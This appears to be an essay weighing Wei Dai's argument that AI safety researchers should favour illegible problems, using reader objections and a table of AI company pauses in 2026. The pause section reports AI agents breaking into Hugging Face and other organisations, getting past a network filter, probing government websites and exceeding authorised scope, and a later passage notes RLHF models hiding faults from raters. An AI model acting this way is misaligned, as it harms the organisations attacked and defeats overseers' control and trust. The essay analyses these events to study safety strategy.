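Many readers doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. One wrote that competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler".

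If these readers are right, much of the argument fails. Suppose the company in the example releases its system in 2030 regardless of what its leaders know. Solving either problem three years early would spare users three years of that problem. Explaining the illegible problem would achieve nothing. Work on legible problems would do good, and could be the better choice if the weapons problem were more dangerous.

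Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems would stop a release. That is correct, but it narrows his argument considerably. Leaders may fully understand a problem and deploy anyway, so making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it only if they also care enough to wait.

One reader made a more specific objection about Carlsmith's work on Anthropic's model specification, a document that describes how the company's AI should behave. The reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a mediocre specification, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse one. This is a strong reply because the reader accepts that some problems delay deployment and denies only that this one does. A researcher therefore needs to know whether solving a legible problem would change the release date before deciding to avoid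 it.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 are better evidence of what leaders do. When AI models broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, leaders did not need to understand machine learning to see that something had gone wrong. The details in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

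| Company | What leaders could see | What they stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same attack, and signs that a new model might have critical hacking abilities | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Break-ins during tests | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
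| OpenAI | An agent that got past a network filter on 20 September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | A model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Shelved |

The Associated Press gave a different reason for the September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

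Companies also resumed work quickly. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical hacking abilities, and on 3 September it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Google announced a new model the next day.

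These events show that companies sometimes stop for a problem they can see. OpenAI gave up working time and a planned release while its rivals carried on. But most of the pauses affected training and testing, and only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is direct evidence about deployment. A company whose agents have broken into another firm also has legal and commercial reasons to stop. Competition still matters. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

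The release of GPT-6 Astra fits Dai's account in another way. He expects leaders to wait only while a problem looks unsolved to them, and OpenAI went ahead once it had restricted what the model would do. Work on legible safeguards may therefore have shortened the delay, as he would predict, although nobody knows how long OpenAI would have waited without them. Every pause also followed an incident or a worrying test result, which is consistent with leaders ignoring illegible problems. This is weak evidence, though, because a company has little reason to announce that it considered a philosophical problem and carried on.

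### Short pauses and long ones

Dai would expect pauses of a few weeks to achieve very little. His list includes the idea that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so each extra year of a pause may achieve more than the one before. Suppose there are five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if unsolved, and researchers solve one every five years. The first five years of a 25-year pause would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 3% to 6%, while the last five would raise it from 50% to 100%.

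This effect is large only if the problems are very dangerous. If each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, solving the first would add 1.8 percentage points and solving the last would add 2, so a short pause that solved only some of them would still bring nearly a proportional share of the benefit. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says he thinks at least one serious risk probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. His examples include the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness. OpenAI's two-week pause gave its engineers time to improve security controls, but it was too short for work on problems like this.

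### Problems that deserve to be obscure

Another reader suggested that legibility might correlate well with importance, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. The reader suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and asked for an example of a problem that had once seemed obscure and now seemed obviously important.

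That request is fair, and a list of problems does not meet it unless the list says which ones have become more legible. If researchers have discussed a problem for fifteen years and still cannot describe how it would lead to disaster, that is some evidence that it won't. However, trying to explain problems is also a way to find out which ones matter. A researcher who spends a month on an obscure problem and cannot produce a plausible disaster can move on, having lost much less time than someone who spent years trying to solve it.

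The same reader thought most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until after people had built a powerful AI, provided they could still correct it, for example by replacing a wrong theory of ethics. But it would be difficult to decide who gets to correct it. If Dai is right about status and morality, the people in control might replace a good theory with a bad one.

### Visible work as a route to hidden problems

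Dai anticipated an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. As Dai restates the objection, researchers may need to align current models before they can learn to solve the less legible problem of aligning systems too capable for people to supervise.

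In the example, suppose researchers can solve the illegible problem only two years after the legible one. If the extra team solves the legible problem in 2031, the company releases the system that year, and people use a flawed system until researchers solve the illegible problem in 2033. People would have used a flawed system for two years without the team too, so the team's work neither helps nor harms. But if the system will not be ready until 2033, both problems are solved by the time of release. Christiano's point is therefore strongest for work done well before powerful AI arrives.

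Dai replies that researchers should also ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. One reader criticized legible work more harshly, arguing that it often makes illegible problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A model trained to please its raters might learn to hide faults they would otherwise have noticed.

Legible problems are also usually easier to solve. A reader argued that the best time for safety work may be just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can reproduce a problem in an existing model and test remedies. Dai compared problems assuming all else was equal, including how easy they were to solve. That is rarely true in practice, so a researcher may do more good by working on a legible problem, even if solving it leads to slightly earlier deployment.

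### Degrees of legibility

Dai admits that he treats legibility as all or nothing for simplicity. One reader pointed out that if a problem becomes legible gradually, trying to solve it may be a good way to make it more legible. For example, a researcher who shows that a safety method fails in a small model has made progress and given leaders a concrete result to look at.

Leaders may also understand a problem without help. Another reader thought that many safety researchers already choose problems that AI companies overlook now but will recognise shortly before they deploy very powerful AI. If the company in the example was going to notice its second problem in 2033 anyway, explaining it earlier would gain nothing, but solving it by then would let the company release a safe system in 2034 instead of 2036. Dai's advice is therefore most useful for problems that leaders would not notice in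 time.

Wei Dai suspects that nobody can explain all of these problems. He suggests persuading leaders that there are probably important problems they do not understand, so that they stop treating a clear list of known problems as permission to proceed. But a leader could say the same of any technology, and would have no way to tell when to stop waiting. The suggestion works better as a reason for caution than as a rule for when to deploy.

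### How Dai and Garfinkel can both be right

Dai's claim that people neglect obscure problems is compatible with Garfinkel's argument that risks nobody can analyse tend to look the most serious, because the two describe different people. Garfinkel described specialists who already take a risk seriously and have found no evidence that would settle it, whereas Dai mainly describes leaders who have not understood the problem well enough to worry. A philosopher may put the danger from some flaw in AI at 10% for years because nothing reduces the estimate, while the head of an AI company has never considered the flaw and releases the system.

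Dai and Garfinkel also mean different things by a clearer view. Dai wants leaders to understand why a problem might be serious, whereas Garfinkel's specialists already understand that and want to know whether it is serious. Explaining a problem to a company's leaders could therefore leave them as worried and uncertain as the specialists. If researchers can analyse the problem properly, Garfinkel expects the result to be reassuring about nine times out of ten, in which case the leaders could release the system with good reason.
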